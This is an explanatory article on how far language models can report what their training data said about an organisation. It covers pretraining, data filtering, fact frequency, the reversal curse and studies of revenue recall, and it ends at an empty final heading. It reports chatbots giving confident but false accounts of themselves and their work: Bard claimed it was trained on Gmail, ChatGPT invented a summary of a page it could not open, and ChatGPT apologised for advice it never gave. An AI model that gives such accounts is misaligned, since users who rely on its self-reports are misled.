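# What a language model can and cannot say about its training data on a specific organisation

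## What is being asked when a model is asked about its training data?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of text, called the training corpus, which now includes much of the public web as well as books and computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People often ask these chatbots what the corpus contained about a particular company, charity, university or agency, and whether the coverage was favourable. The chatbots tend to answer readily, but their answers are weak evidence about the corpus.

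### Bard and Gmail

Google opened its chatbot Bard to a first group of users on 21 March 2023, and within a day the academic Kate Crawford asked it where its dataset came from. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) reproduced the reply in full in *Don't trust AI to talk accurately about itself*. It listed public datasets (such as Wikipedia, GitHub and Stack Overflow), data from partner companies, and "Google's internal data", which "includes data from Google Search, Gmail, and other products".

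Crawford posted a screenshot, adding that she assumed the answer was wrong, since otherwise Google was crossing serious legal boundaries. According to ACS's *Google denies training its AI with your emails* (2023), a Google account replied that Bard "is not trained on Gmail data". A spokesperson told The Register that Bard sometimes presents inaccurate information confidently, that this was an example, and that Google does not use personal data from Gmail to improve Bard (*Google says it did not train its AI chatbot Bard on your private emails*, 2023). Google then went further than a denial and added a line to Bard's FAQ on whether it used Gmail data: "Bard does not have the ability to determine these facts".

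Not everyone accepted this. The email company Skiff, in a post that survives in beSpacific's *Why won’t Google give a straight answer on whether Bard was trained on Gmail data?*, pointed out that Google's denials avoided the past tense and leaned on the word "personal". Skiff also noted that Google had openly trained an earlier Gmail feature, Smart Compose, on users' emails. These are fair complaints about Google's wording. Against them stands Google's paper on LaMDA, the model behind Bard, which gives a breakdown of the pretraining data: half of it dialogue from public forums, the rest Wikipedia, programming sites and other web documents. Email does not appear. (The breakdown covers LaMDA's pretraining and would not reveal what Google added later for Bard.)

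Even if Skiff's suspicion had been right, Bard's reply would not have been evidence for it. As Willison explains, the model continues text in a statistically likely way and has no separate mechanism for questions about itself. Once the reply contained the words "Google's internal data", a list of Google products was an obvious continuation, and Gmail is one of the most famous. The pretraining corpus also cannot contain a description of the finished model, because the text has to exist before the model does. Bard could in principle have looked the answer up, because it had access to Google's search index, but Willison concluded that it either had not done so or had garbled what it found.

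The reply would count as evidence only if Bard were more likely to produce it when Google had trained on Gmail than when Google had not. Nothing about how Bard generates replies gives a reason to think so. Articles about Smart Compose may well have taught the model to put "Gmail" and "training" in the same sentence without its processing any emails. The reply was also partly correct, since LaMDA's data did include Wikipedia. Readers had no way to tell which item was unsound, because the reply presented them all in the same list and the same tone.

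Google has since renamed Bard Gemini. In November 2025, it denied that it trains Gemini on Gmail content, in a statement that BGR reprinted in *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*. Google's help page *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* warns that Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including when users ask how Google trained it.

### What training does

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Willison (2024), in *Training is not the same as chatting*, puts the average token at about three quarters of a word. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over the corpus and has it predict each next token. After every batch of predictions, an automatic procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens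 a little more probable. The next stage, post-training, involves far less data. The developer uses example answers and human ratings to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

Training produces a file of weights. Willison quotes Jason Clinton, an Anthropic engineer, who describes one unchanging file that tens of thousands of servers load and run. The file does not come with the training corpus. When a user types a question, the model computes how probable each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats. It does not always pick the most probable one because, as Google (2023) explained when it launched Bard, some flexibility makes responses more creative. A user who asks the same question twice can therefore get two different accounts of the same corpus.

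Conversation does not alter the weights either. If a press officer corrects a chatbot about her employer, her corrections will not carry over to other users' conversations. Some chatbots have a "memory" feature, which stores short notes and inserts them into that user's later conversations. The developer might train a future model on the conversation if its terms allow that.

A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights alone. Researchers can check by experiment that this knowledge comes from the corpus. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) compared models pretrained on anonymised text with models trained on ordinary text. On LAMA, a test of factual recall, anonymisation cut one model's accuracy from 34.7% to 3.9%, and a larger model's from 40.3% to 3.8%.

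The test was closed-book, meaning the model had to answer without supplied documents or web search. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), which tests recall of rarely mentioned facts, applies the same rule strictly, giving the model only the question.

### Four claims about one charity

The Tarnbeck Reading Trust does not exist. It is an invented example: a charity with four staff that sends volunteers into the primary schools of an equally invented English town to read with children. Suppose that someone asks a chatbot, with web search off, what its training data said about the trust. The chatbot replies that the trust started in 1998, that the data included the trust's website, the local newspaper and some charity directories, and that the coverage was mostly favourable. A person who accepts this reply has accepted four claims:

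- The trust started in 1998.
- The model knows that the trust started in 1998.
- The training corpus contained pages that gave 1998 as the starting year.
- Those pages came from the trust's website, the local newspaper and charity directories, and were mostly favourable.

The starting year is a fact about the trust. A reader could check it in the trust's founding document or its entry in the charity register without knowing anything about AI.

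The model "knows" the year a charity started if it can reliably state that year from its weights. A single correct reply does not show this, because a model that has learned that many small charities date from the 1990s can guess a year in that decade and be right about one time in ten. Better evidence would come from asking repeatedly, in new conversations and different wordings, and from asking about similar charities that do not exist. A model that confidently gives a starting year for those as well is probably guessing.

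Whether the corpus contained pages with the date is a question about files the developer holds. The model's answers are some evidence about this. If the model reliably produces a detail that would be hard to guess, some training text probably conveyed that detail, as the experiment with anonymised text suggests. No page need have stated the year, however, since a 2023 news item about the trust's twenty-fifth anniversary would have been enough.

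The reverse inference, from "the model doesn't know" to "the corpus didn't contain it", is much less reliable. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 2,104 closed-book questions whose answers the researchers had confirmed were in Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 76.4% right, while GPT-5 got 55.8% and Claude 4.5 Opus 30.6%. The researchers had selected questions that other models found hard, so these scores are not typical, but they show that a model can fail on many facts that were very likely in its corpus. We can say only "very likely" because the researchers, who work at Google, chose Wikipedia on the common assumption that every developer trains on it.

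Checking the claim about sources and tone takes far more than any of this. Someone would have to find every page in the corpus that mentions the trust, record where each came from, and read them all for tone. They would need every page because "mostly" describes a proportion, which nobody can work out without the total. Most developers do not publish their corpora, so outsiders can rarely do this. When authors sued OpenAI over copyright, their lawyers had to negotiate for access to the data, which OpenAI had never before let an outside party see. Futurism reports that the lawyers could view it only in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection.

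It is tempting to reason that a chatbot which got the date right has probably got the rest right too. To see why this fails, imagine two corpora, each with 40 pages on the trust. In one, 30 pages praise its volunteers and 10 are neutral. In the other, 30 pages complain that it failed to vet its volunteers and 10 are neutral. All 40 pages give the starting year in both cases. A model that learned from either corpus could answer "1998" equally well, so:

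P(answers 1998 | mostly favourable pages) ≈ P(answers 1998 | mostly hostile pages)

Evidence that is equally probable under two hypotheses should not change the odds between them. The correct date is therefore no evidence of the pages' tone, and for the same reason it is very weak evidence of which sites they came from.

The model's description of the trust would probably differ between the two cases, at least if the weights had retained much from those pages. The tone of the description is a better clue than the date, but still a poor one. Most writing about small reading charities is friendly, and a model that had learned nothing about this trust could produce a friendly paragraph from that general pattern.

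The question "What did your training data say about the trust?" also assumes that the data contained something about it. In *ChatGPT will apologize for anything*, from AI Weirdness, a user tells ChatGPT that it once advised hiring a giraffe as chief executive, though that conversation never took place. The post criticises people for treating the apologies and explanations that chatbots generate as though they described real past events. Asking about the trust in this way invites the same kind of reply.

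### What web search adds

Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. According to Willison, the software runs a search and pastes the results invisibly into the conversation, and the model continues from there. This is an improvement for questions about the year the trust started, because the search may find the register entry, and the user can open the link and check.

The search result does not show what is in the corpus. The search returns pages that are on the web today, and the register entry may have gone online after the developer finished collecting text, or the developer may have filtered it out. The corpus may also include pages on the trust that have since disappeared from the web. The links under an answer are therefore not a list of training sources, though they look much like one.

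Even for facts about the world, search helps only if it retrieves good information. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% on a test of fast-changing knowledge without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's own search tool. The model did worse with two other search tools (41.0% and 36.1%) than without search. A link also doesn't guarantee that the model has processed the page. In 2024 Willison described how an editor at The Verge pasted the address of one of his own articles into ChatGPT. The Verge's site had blocked ChatGPT from opening the page, and ChatGPT produced an entirely invented summary.

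Search also makes it harder to see what the model already knew. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines AI agents on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require extensive browsing. With all tools removed, the best agent answered 44.5% of them in at least one of four attempts. When agents did search, more than half of their queries built on details that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning rather than in retrieved text. So an answer with links may have come from the model's weights, with search only confirming it. On a new set of questions about obscure events from the previous 90 days, every agent scored below 2% without tools. A test of what a model knows about the Tarnbeck Reading Trust should start with search off, though search should stay on for someone who only wants to know when the trust started.

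### Text by an organisation and text about it

"Pages about the trust" covers both what the trust writes (its website, annual reports, job adverts and press releases) and what other people write about it (news stories, inspection reports, parents' forum posts and perhaps the occasional complaint). Either can give the year the trust started, but they are not equivalent evidence of whether the trust is any good, since hardly any charity calls its own work poor.

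The distinction matters most for small organisations, because few other people write about them. If nearly everything about the trust in a corpus came from the trust itself, a favourable answer from the chatbot might be little more than the trust's own publicity reworded. But the user is likely to take it as what other people think of the trust.

A web address does not reliably show whether the trust or someone independent wrote the text. A regulator's website may host the trustees' annual report, and a short-staffed local newspaper may print the trust's press release almost unchanged under a reporter's name. A tally by site would wrongly count both as independent coverage.

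## What remains of the documents about an organisation after training?

Suppose the Tarnbeck Reading Trust puts a page of about 300 words called "Our history" on its website, including the sentence "The Tarnbeck Reading Trust started in 1998". If a developer collects this page and trains a model on it, the training slightly changes the model's weights, but the model does not keep the page itself.

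### From the website to the corpus

Developers get much of their web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large part of the web and lets anyone download the result. Its August 2026 crawl took two weeks and collected 2.14 billion pages from 33.1 million registered domains (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026). That is about 65 pages per domain, so the crawl probably captured only part of many larger sites. The trust's history page could easily be in one crawl and missing from the next.

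Software then has to separate the text from the menus and layout, and many pages can be lost at this step. *RefinedGAW* (2026) describes a dataset made from repeated crawls of German academic websites. Its builders started with 1.88 billion captured pages and kept only those that yielded more than 300 characters of text. Failed extraction and the length rule together removed 58% of the pages. The history page, at perhaps 1,800 characters, would be kept, but a two-line entry in a charity directory would not. For a very small charity, such entries may be a large part of what other people have written about it.

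Developers next remove duplicates. *RefinedGAW* computed a short fingerprint of each text and kept one copy per fingerprint, which reduced 786 million documents to 111 million. This method catches only exact copies. If three directories carry an identical paragraph about the trust and nothing else, one copy remains, but if the local newspaper prints the trust's press release with a new first sentence, both versions remain. Many developers also search for near-copies, and might catch the newspaper's version. The number of web pages about the trust is therefore a poor guide to how many a model processes.

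Most developers also filter for quality, typically by scoring each page with a classifier and discarding those that score below a threshold. *Blind Men and the Elephant* took its test questions from pages below such a threshold, on the reasoning that these pages hold rare facts that the usual filtering removes.

The remaining documents go into a training mix. The pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* (2025), a pair of models with published training data, contained 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic PDFs, code and other text. A later stage reused the highest-quality part, so the models may have processed some pages twice. The developers stopped pretraining the larger model after 5.5 trillion tokens, which left out about 7% of the mix, so a page can be in a published dataset without having affected a particular model.

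### From the corpus to the weights

At three quarters of a word per token, the history page comes to about 400 tokens. The model processes them in order and assigns a probability to each one, given the tokens before it. The training procedure then computes a number called the loss, which Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, write as a sum over every token of every document. For a single document it is:

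L(θ) = − Σᵢ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and P is the probability the model gives to the actual next token. Suppose that after "The Tarnbeck Reading Trust started in", the model gives "1998" a probability of 2% (treating the year as one token for simplicity). That token adds −log 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. If the probability were 4%, it would add 3.2. For each weight, the procedure calculates which direction of change would reduce the loss and moves the weight slightly that way.

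Training adjusts the weights for a whole batch of text at once. The smaller *Olmo 3* model, with 7 billion weights, processed about 4 million tokens per batch, so the history page would make up one ten-thousandth of a batch. Each weight moves by a single amount that combines the contributions of all the texts in the batch. Nobody can recover the page's contribution from that amount, just as nobody can recover one number from the sum of ten thousand. The weights change again with every later batch, and the full mix makes about 1.5 million batches of this size. The page also has no weights of its own, because practically all the weights in a model of this type take part in every prediction.

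The formula also has no term for the page's address or the date someone collected it. *RefinedGAW* keeps addresses and timestamps as metadata, which a researcher can look up separately from the text. Unless a developer adds them to the text, training does not teach the model to predict them or connect them with the facts on the page. A page may mention its own address or the date of its last update. The model learns those words like any others and might later repeat them, but they are not a record of where it got the starting year.

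We could infer little about the age of the facts from a collection date. In *What Improves During Pretraining?*, Su, Wu and colleagues (2026) used models trained on separate yearly portions of the web, and they point out that each year's portion also contains much older text.

A model can sometimes reproduce a long passage word for word, as if it had stored the document, but this does not reliably identify a document it was trained on. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) removed 1,000 passages from the training data of a model with 1.5 billion parameters (weights). The model could still complete 74.4% of those passages word for word, presumably because similar or overlapping text remained elsewhere in the training data.

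### How much exposure does a fact need?

The cleanest way to find out what a model retains is to insert an invented fact into its training data a known number of times, then test the model. Chang and colleagues did this in 2024. According to Lee and colleagues, the model's recall improved a little with each exposure and decayed between exposures.

Bordt and Pawelczyk instead asked how much text it takes to teach a model a fact. They took four texts about fictional but realistic entities and had another model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. At regular intervals during training, their software checked the probability the model assigned to the facts, then inserted more or fewer paraphrases to keep the model on course. At the end, the model correctly answered 25% of the questions, which were specific enough that guessing would almost never work. Each text and its paraphrases made up about 0.003%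 of the training data, which is some 6.5 million tokens, or more than 16,000 pages the length of the trust's history. This figure is rough, partly because the model may learn less from machine-written paraphrases than from natural text.

*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a much lower requirement. In models with 360 million parameters, accuracy on invented facts rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000. Those tests were multiple choice, which is easier than producing an answer unaided, so the two results are not directly comparable. But by either figure, small models would learn almost nothing from the few pages likely to exist about a charity with four staff.

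How much a model retains of a text depends on forgetting as well as repetition. Bordt and Pawelczyk put the answers to test questions into the training data. Repeating each answer four times raised the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, while repeating it 144 times raised it by 19. They also tracked individual batches and found that the text in a batch became much more probable immediately after the model trained on it, but that much of this gain then faded.

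Models seem to learn more facts from varied texts than from repeated copies of the same text. Lee and colleagues trained models further on 36 recent documents (computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports), either unchanged or rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers. They kept the amount of text on each subject equal. A model with 7 billion parameters initially scored 34.3% on multiple-choice questions about facts in the originals. It scored 37.2% after training on repeated copies of the originals and 42.3% after training on only the rewritten versions, although it then gave the exact wording of the originals a lower probability. If this carries over to organisations, a model should learn more about the trust from ten articles that each describe it in their own way than from ten sites with the same paragraph from its press office.

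### Frequency in real corpora

With real facts, researchers have to estimate exposure by searching the corpus. In the best-known early attempt, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city Dante was born in. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

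Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, and found that people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. They also trained a second model after deleting every relevant document for a sample of questions, which removed about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents. It hardly changed on those that had lost only a few, because the original model had already done badly on them.

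They estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. That now looks too pessimistic. *Blind Men and the Elephant* tested models on questions drawn from little-used web pages, and the three best models gave at least one correct answer to more than 97% of them. The top scorer, Kimi K3, is an open model with more than a trillion parameters. But many of the questions concern very famous subjects, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, so they are a much easier test than questions about the Tarnbeck Reading Trust would be.

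The general pattern still holds for newer models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 references to scholarly works. Model size and the topic's frequency in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 models from four families, and 74 to 94% within single families.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could examine the link more directly in *NanoKnow* because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose pretraining corpus of 97 million documents is fully public. For each of 14,180 questions from two standard tests, they retrieved the 100 best-matching documents from the corpus, checked which contained the answer, and had another model discard coincidental matches. For example, the answer to a question about who won a women's basketball title was South Carolina, and one discarded page only mentioned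 another team's loss to South Carolina. After this filtering, 66.2% of the questions in one test and 70.9% in the other had an answer somewhere in the corpus.

Accuracy was more than twice as high on questions answered in more than 50 documents as on questions answered in 1 to 5. The smallest models, with 561 million parameters, got almost everything wrong however often the answer appeared.

On the first test, a nanochat model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered only 22.4% of the questions whose answers were in its training data. When Gu and colleagues pasted a passage from that data into the prompt, the model got 47.6% right. Pasting in the passage should have made little difference if training had left the model with a copy it could consult.

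We can also use these results to estimate roughly how likely it is that the corpus contained an answer, given whether the model answered correctly. Under a stricter marking scheme, the same model got 19.6% right when the corpus contained the answer and 0.8% right when the search had found none. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the corpus contained it by 0.196 / 0.008, or about 25, and a wrong answer multiplies them by 0.804 / 0.992, or about 0.81. The probability that the corpus contained the answer was 66% before the model was asked. It rises to 98% after a correct answer and is still 61% after a wrong one.

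These results come from one small model answering general-knowledge questions, and the search may have missed some documents. A better model would fail less often on what its corpus contained, so its failures would be stronger evidence that the corpus lacked the answer. The factor of 25 depends on the answer being hard to guess. If a model with no exposure could guess the trust's starting year one time in ten, the factor would drop to about 2.

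### "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team"

All this assumes that we can count how often a corpus mentions something, which is difficult for organisations. Kandpal and colleagues checked a sample of the documents their method had counted as relevant and found that 40% contained nothing useful for answering the question. Su and colleagues note that exact-text search tools miss any passage that states the same fact in other words.

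Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, illustrate the problem with the Buffalo Bills, an American football team. Their example is the Wikipedia article on Josh Allen, who plays for the team. It refers to the Bills in several ways, and also mentions the city of Buffalo:

| Words in the article | What they refer to | Does a search for "Buffalo Bills" match? | Does a search for "Buffalo" match? |
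|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffalo Bills" | the team | yes | yes |
| "the Bills" | the team | no | no |
| "his Buffalo tenure" | the team | no | yes |
| "the team" | the team | no | no |
| "Buffalo, New York" | the city | no | yes, wrongly |

Searching for the full name misses most of the references, while searching for the short name also returns text about the city and the animal. Adding "Bills" to the search would return text about legislation and invoices.

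Training splits long documents into chunks, and in *LMEnt* the model processes each chunk separately, so a search for a full name that appears once in an article finds only the chunk that contains it. The second chunk of the Allen article is about the player's work for a children's hospital and contains "Buffalo" only as the name of the city, so a search for "Buffalo" would wrongly count it as a text about the team.

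The reverse would happen with the trust's annual report, which might give the full name on the cover and write "the charity" for the next sixty pages. If a later chunk contains "the charity started in 1998", the model can't tell which charity that is. A search for the obvious short form, "Reading Trust", might return many different trusts in the English town of Reading.

To get round this, Gottesman and colleagues labelled every mention of every entity in English Wikipedia with that entity's identifier in Wikidata, a public database. They used the links Wikipedia's editors had made, software that recognises names, and software that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. Researchers can then search for the identifier instead of the name. The models never process the labels.

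The team compared the identifier method with several kinds of text search on 1,000 entities, using another model to judge whether each result referred to the entity. The identifier method found more correct chunks for 66.3 to 80.4% of entities, depending on the kind of text search. Even in long lists, more than 97% of its results were correct, while text search fell to 84% in one version and 27% in another. Adding an entity's alternative names to a text search made it worse, because the extra false matches outweighed the extra correct ones. Anyone who estimates an organisation's coverage by searching for its name and abbreviations will probably have the same problem.

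This would be harder to do well on the open web, where pages lack Wikipedia's consistent links. The labels would also have nothing to point to for an organisation too small to have a Wikidata identifier. OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output to its training text, does not solve the problem either, because it relies on shared wording.

Gottesman and colleagues used the better counts to re-examine the effect of frequency, training 12 models on the labelled text, the largest with 1 billion parameters. The number of chunks that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer predicted accuracy better than the number that mentioned either one alone, and better than the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page. So a model will not learn the trust's starting year from a thousand pages that name the trust unless some of them also give the year.

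Frequency only partly determined which facts a model retained. The 1-billion-parameter model learned more of the frequent facts overall, but during training it also forgot 5.2% of facts that had appeared more than 1,000 times and learned 8% of those that had appeared 10 times or fewer. Larger models did better on facts with at least 100 shared chunks but hardly better on rarer ones. This small gain on rarer facts probably does not extend to the models people use today. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 failed completely on 81% of questions at 2 billion parameters and on only 8.5% at 397 billion.

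Explicit naming seemed to help too. Among facts that appeared more than 1,000 times, the ones the model got right had a larger share of chunks that named both the subject and the answer, rather than using "he" or "the team". The difference was small for less frequent facts and absent for those that appeared 10 times or fewer, since nearly all of those chunks used explicit names. This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing for a causal effect by replacing pronouns with names in the training text.

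### The reversal curse

Even when the corpus states a fact plainly and often, a model may be able to use it in only one direction. If many pages contain the sentence "The founder of the Tarnbeck Reading Trust is Joan Pellow" (another invented example), a model trained on them may correctly name the trust's founder but fail when asked which charity Joan Pellow founded. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse in a 2024 paper, describing it as learning "A is B" without learning "B is A".

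*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains why the summary is slightly misleading. The reversal curse concerns real inverses, such as "X founded Y" and "Y's founder is X". "The trust is a charity" does not imply "a charity is the trust", so a model that doesn't swap those is correct.

Word order seems to be the cause. Training on the sentence above makes "Joan Pellow" more probable after the trust's name, but does not directly make the trust's name more probable after "Joan Pellow". *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) tested this with controlled data and ruled out the alternative explanation that models do not understand inverse relations. When the training data presented facts in both orders, the difference between forward and reverse questions nearly vanished.

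Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* that even a very simple model that predicts text from left to right can overcome the reversal curse with a suitable change to its training data. Some researchers had regarded the curse as a built-in limit of such models. In the paper's experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters went from almost no correct reversals to 50%.

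This probably affects well-known organisations less, because people state the facts about them in many different orders. A small charity's founder may be named only on the charity's own site, always in the same sentence. If a chatbot does not recognise her name, it is worth asking it about the charity before concluding anything about the corpus.

### When documents disagree

Organisations often have more than one plausible starting date. The trust's volunteers might have begun visiting schools in 1996, two years before it registered as a charity, and different pages might give different years. Nobody resolves this during training. If nine texts give 1998 and one gives 1996 after otherwise identical words, the loss is lowest when the model gives 1998 a probability of 90% and 1996 a probability of 10%. These probabilities depend on how many texts give each year, even if the one text that gives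 1996 is the official register. A chatbot that tends to pick the most probable answer will usually say 1998 without mentioning 1996.

*Blind Men and the Elephant* (August 2026) tested what models retain when reliable sources support more than one answer to a question. It used 1,094 such questions, and the 32 models tested were instructed to give every value they recalled. Kimi K3 did best, giving all the supported answers on 52.4% of questions, only some on 45.3%, and none on 2.4%.

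One question was when Grameen Bank, the Bangladeshi microlender, was founded. The sources gave 1974 and 1976. Of the 32 models, 27 gave one of these years, five gave neither, and none gave both. On average, models gave complete answers to 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events (the study does not separate these), but only 12.0% of those about government and civic affairs. For 206 of the 1,094 questions, no model gave a complete answer.

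The researchers also counted how many web documents supported each answer. When more documents supported the more common answer, models had fewer complete failures but gave more one-sided answers. Models gave complete answers more often when more documents supported the rarer answer, with an increase of one standard deviation associated with a rise of 15 percentage points. This fits the nine-to-one example, but these are associations, and the counts come from a public web dataset that stands in for the models' real corpora, most of which are secret. The number of supporting documents in any particular model's training data could be quite different.

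The questions are mostly about facts such as dates, prices and vote counts, so the study does not show what happens to conflicting opinions. If the same is true of opinions, a chatbot might repeat the trust's favourable account of itself and omit the single inspection report that criticised it. A user could not tell from the answer that the report was in the training data.

Conflicts between documents in a prompt differ from conflicts in training data because the model can process a label giving each document's source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models contradictory documents with invented sources. The models preferred information attributed to governments and newspapers over information attributed to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim was enough to reverse this preference.

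The prompt can also conflict with the weights. Gottesman and colleagues gave their model false statements such as "The capital of France is Rome", then had it complete "The capital of France is". The model was most likely to adopt the false answer when its corpus had rarely mentioned the subject together with the true answer. Their models had no post-training, and a modern chatbot may adopt false statements less often. It would probably still be most prone to do so with a little-known charity, so someone who asks what its training data said about "the Tarnbeck Reading Trust, founded in 2003" may well get 2003 back.

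## How accurate are models about real companies?

Listed companies are convenient for testing how accurately models answer questions about organisations. They publish accounts every year, so researchers can mark thousands of answers automatically. But they are also among the best-documented organisations in the world, so models will probably do much worse on a charity with four staff.

### Revenue questions

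Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, wrote 197,011 closed-book questions of the form "What was the revenue of [company] in financial year [year]?" The questions covered 17,621 companies listed on US stock exchanges and the years 1980 to 2022, including companies that had since gone bankrupt or left the stock market. Leaving those out would have made the test easier, because surviving companies tend to be better known.

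Software extracted the number from each answer and compared it with the figure in Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. An answer within 10% of that figure counted as correct, and a number further off counted as a hallucination, the usual term for a fluent statement that is false or unsupported. Answers with no number formed a third group. The researchers also tried thresholds of 5% and 20% on GPT-4o and found the same patterns.

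Llama-3-70B-Chat, an open model from Meta, was right for 54.17% of companies for 2017 but only 6.32% for 1995. The three other models that answered the full set (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B-Chat) also did better on recent years. Part of the reason could be that many companies from 1995 no longer exist and few people write about them. That is not the whole explanation, because the models were still more accurate on recent years when Shah and colleagues looked separately at 430 companies with records for all 43 years.

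### Size, attention and readability

The models were much more accurate about larger companies. Shah and colleagues measured size by market value, which is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, and compared companies within the same year. They report the effect in log odds. The odds of a correct answer are the probability of getting it right divided by the probability of not getting it right, and log odds are the logarithm of that number. For Llama-3-70B, a tenfold larger market value adds 1.0091 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by e^1.0091, or about 2.7. If the model has a 20% chance of being right about one company, its chance for a company ten times larger is:

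- odds for the smaller company: 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25
- odds for the larger company: 0.25 × 2.74 = 0.69
- chance for the larger company: 0.69 / 1.69 = 41%

Another tenfold increase would bring it to about 65%. For a company so obscure that the model starts with a 2% chance, the first tenfold increase brings it to only about 5%. The multiplier was similar for the other models, from 2.5 for GPT-4o to 3.6 for GPT-4o-mini.

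Shah and colleagues also tested three measures of investor attention and one of how hard a company's annual filing is to read. The last column converts their results into the change in the odds of a correct answer when the measure rises by one standard deviation:

| Measure | Years | Change in odds, across four models |
|---|---|---|
| Users of the trading app Robinhood who hold the share | 2018–2020 | +11% to +77% |
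| Visits to the company's filings on the regulator's website | 2003–2017 | +6% to +11% |
| Unusual levels of news reading and searching on Bloomberg terminals | 2010–2020 | +1% to +2% |
| Difficulty of the annual filing (Bog Index) | 1994–2020 | −3% to −9% |

Each measure was tested in a separate regression that did not adjust for company size. Large companies attract more small investors and more visits to their filings, so these results may partly reflect the effect of size. The Bloomberg measure compares interest in a share with interest in the same share over the previous month. It therefore picks up sudden bursts of attention rather than lasting fame, which may be why its effect is so small.

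The same pattern appeared in a side experiment on Spanish football clubs. Shah and colleagues asked Llama-3-70B how many points a club had finished a season with, and counted answers within 5% as correct. The model did better on recent seasons and on clubs that had finished higher in the table. The odds of a correct answer were about 23 times lower for second-division clubs than for first-division clubs.

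### Why larger companies also draw more hallucinations

The models also gave more wrong numbers about larger companies. A tenfold larger market value multiplied the odds of a wrong number by about 1.2 for Llama-3-70B and 1.8 for Llama-3-8B. Right and wrong answers can both become more common because a model can also give no number at all.

Suppose that Llama-3-70B gives a right number for 20 out of 100 smaller companies, a wrong number for 50 and no number for 30. These starting figures are invented, but the right-hand column applies the multipliers from the study:

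| | 100 smaller companies | 100 companies ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Right number | 20 | 41 |
| Wrong number | 50 | 55 |
| No number | 30 | 4 |
| Wrong numbers as a share of failed answers | 63% | 93% |
| Right numbers as a share of all numbers given | 29% | 43% |

The model almost never declines to answer questions about larger companies, and most of the additional answers it gives are right. Wrong numbers are also more common than for smaller companies, but a user still has somewhat more reason to trust a number the model gives about a larger one.

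Shah and colleagues track hallucination over time as wrong numbers divided by failed answers, the fourth row of the table. This rate can rise simply because a model declines less often. Llama-3-70B had a much higher rate than the other three models in recent years, but more than half of its answers for 2017 were right. The paper also describes the graph of this rate as showing the percentage of companies for which a model hallucinates, which would be a different quantity. The regressions on company size, however, use all answers.

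Shah and colleagues suggest that the models are more confident about large companies and recent years, though the study did not measure confidence. If a chatbot readily gives a figure for a company, the company is probably fairly well known, but the figure may still be wrong.

### What public filings imply about exposure

Since 1995, anyone has been able to read US companies' annual filings in EDGAR, the online database of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. Shah and colleagues expected models to be more accurate about the years from 1995 onwards, and they generally were. However, these results do not establish that the models learned the figures from the filings.

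A public filing may not be in a model's training data. Even if a developer collected it, the revenue figure may have been in a table that the extraction software garbled, or many pages after the last mention of the company's name. Small listed companies also have to file, so if filings were the main source, we would expect accuracy to depend much less on company size than it does. This suggests that models learn a lot from what other people write about a company, such as news stories and Wikipedia articles. The evidence isn't conclusive, because more websites may copy the filings of large companies.

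All the models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020, although the filings for those years were just as public. Shah and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that people keep mentioning a year's revenue long after the year ends, so a developer who collected text in 2023 would have found more about 2018 than about 2022.

A correct answer is not good evidence that the corpus contained a particular filing either. Annual reports usually repeat earlier figures for comparison, so a model could learn a company's 1995 revenue from its 1996 report. The 10% margin also lets some guesses count as correct. If a company's revenue grew by 4% a year, a model that knew only the 2017 figure could repeat it for every year from 2015 to 2019 and be marked correct five times.

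### Judgements about named companies

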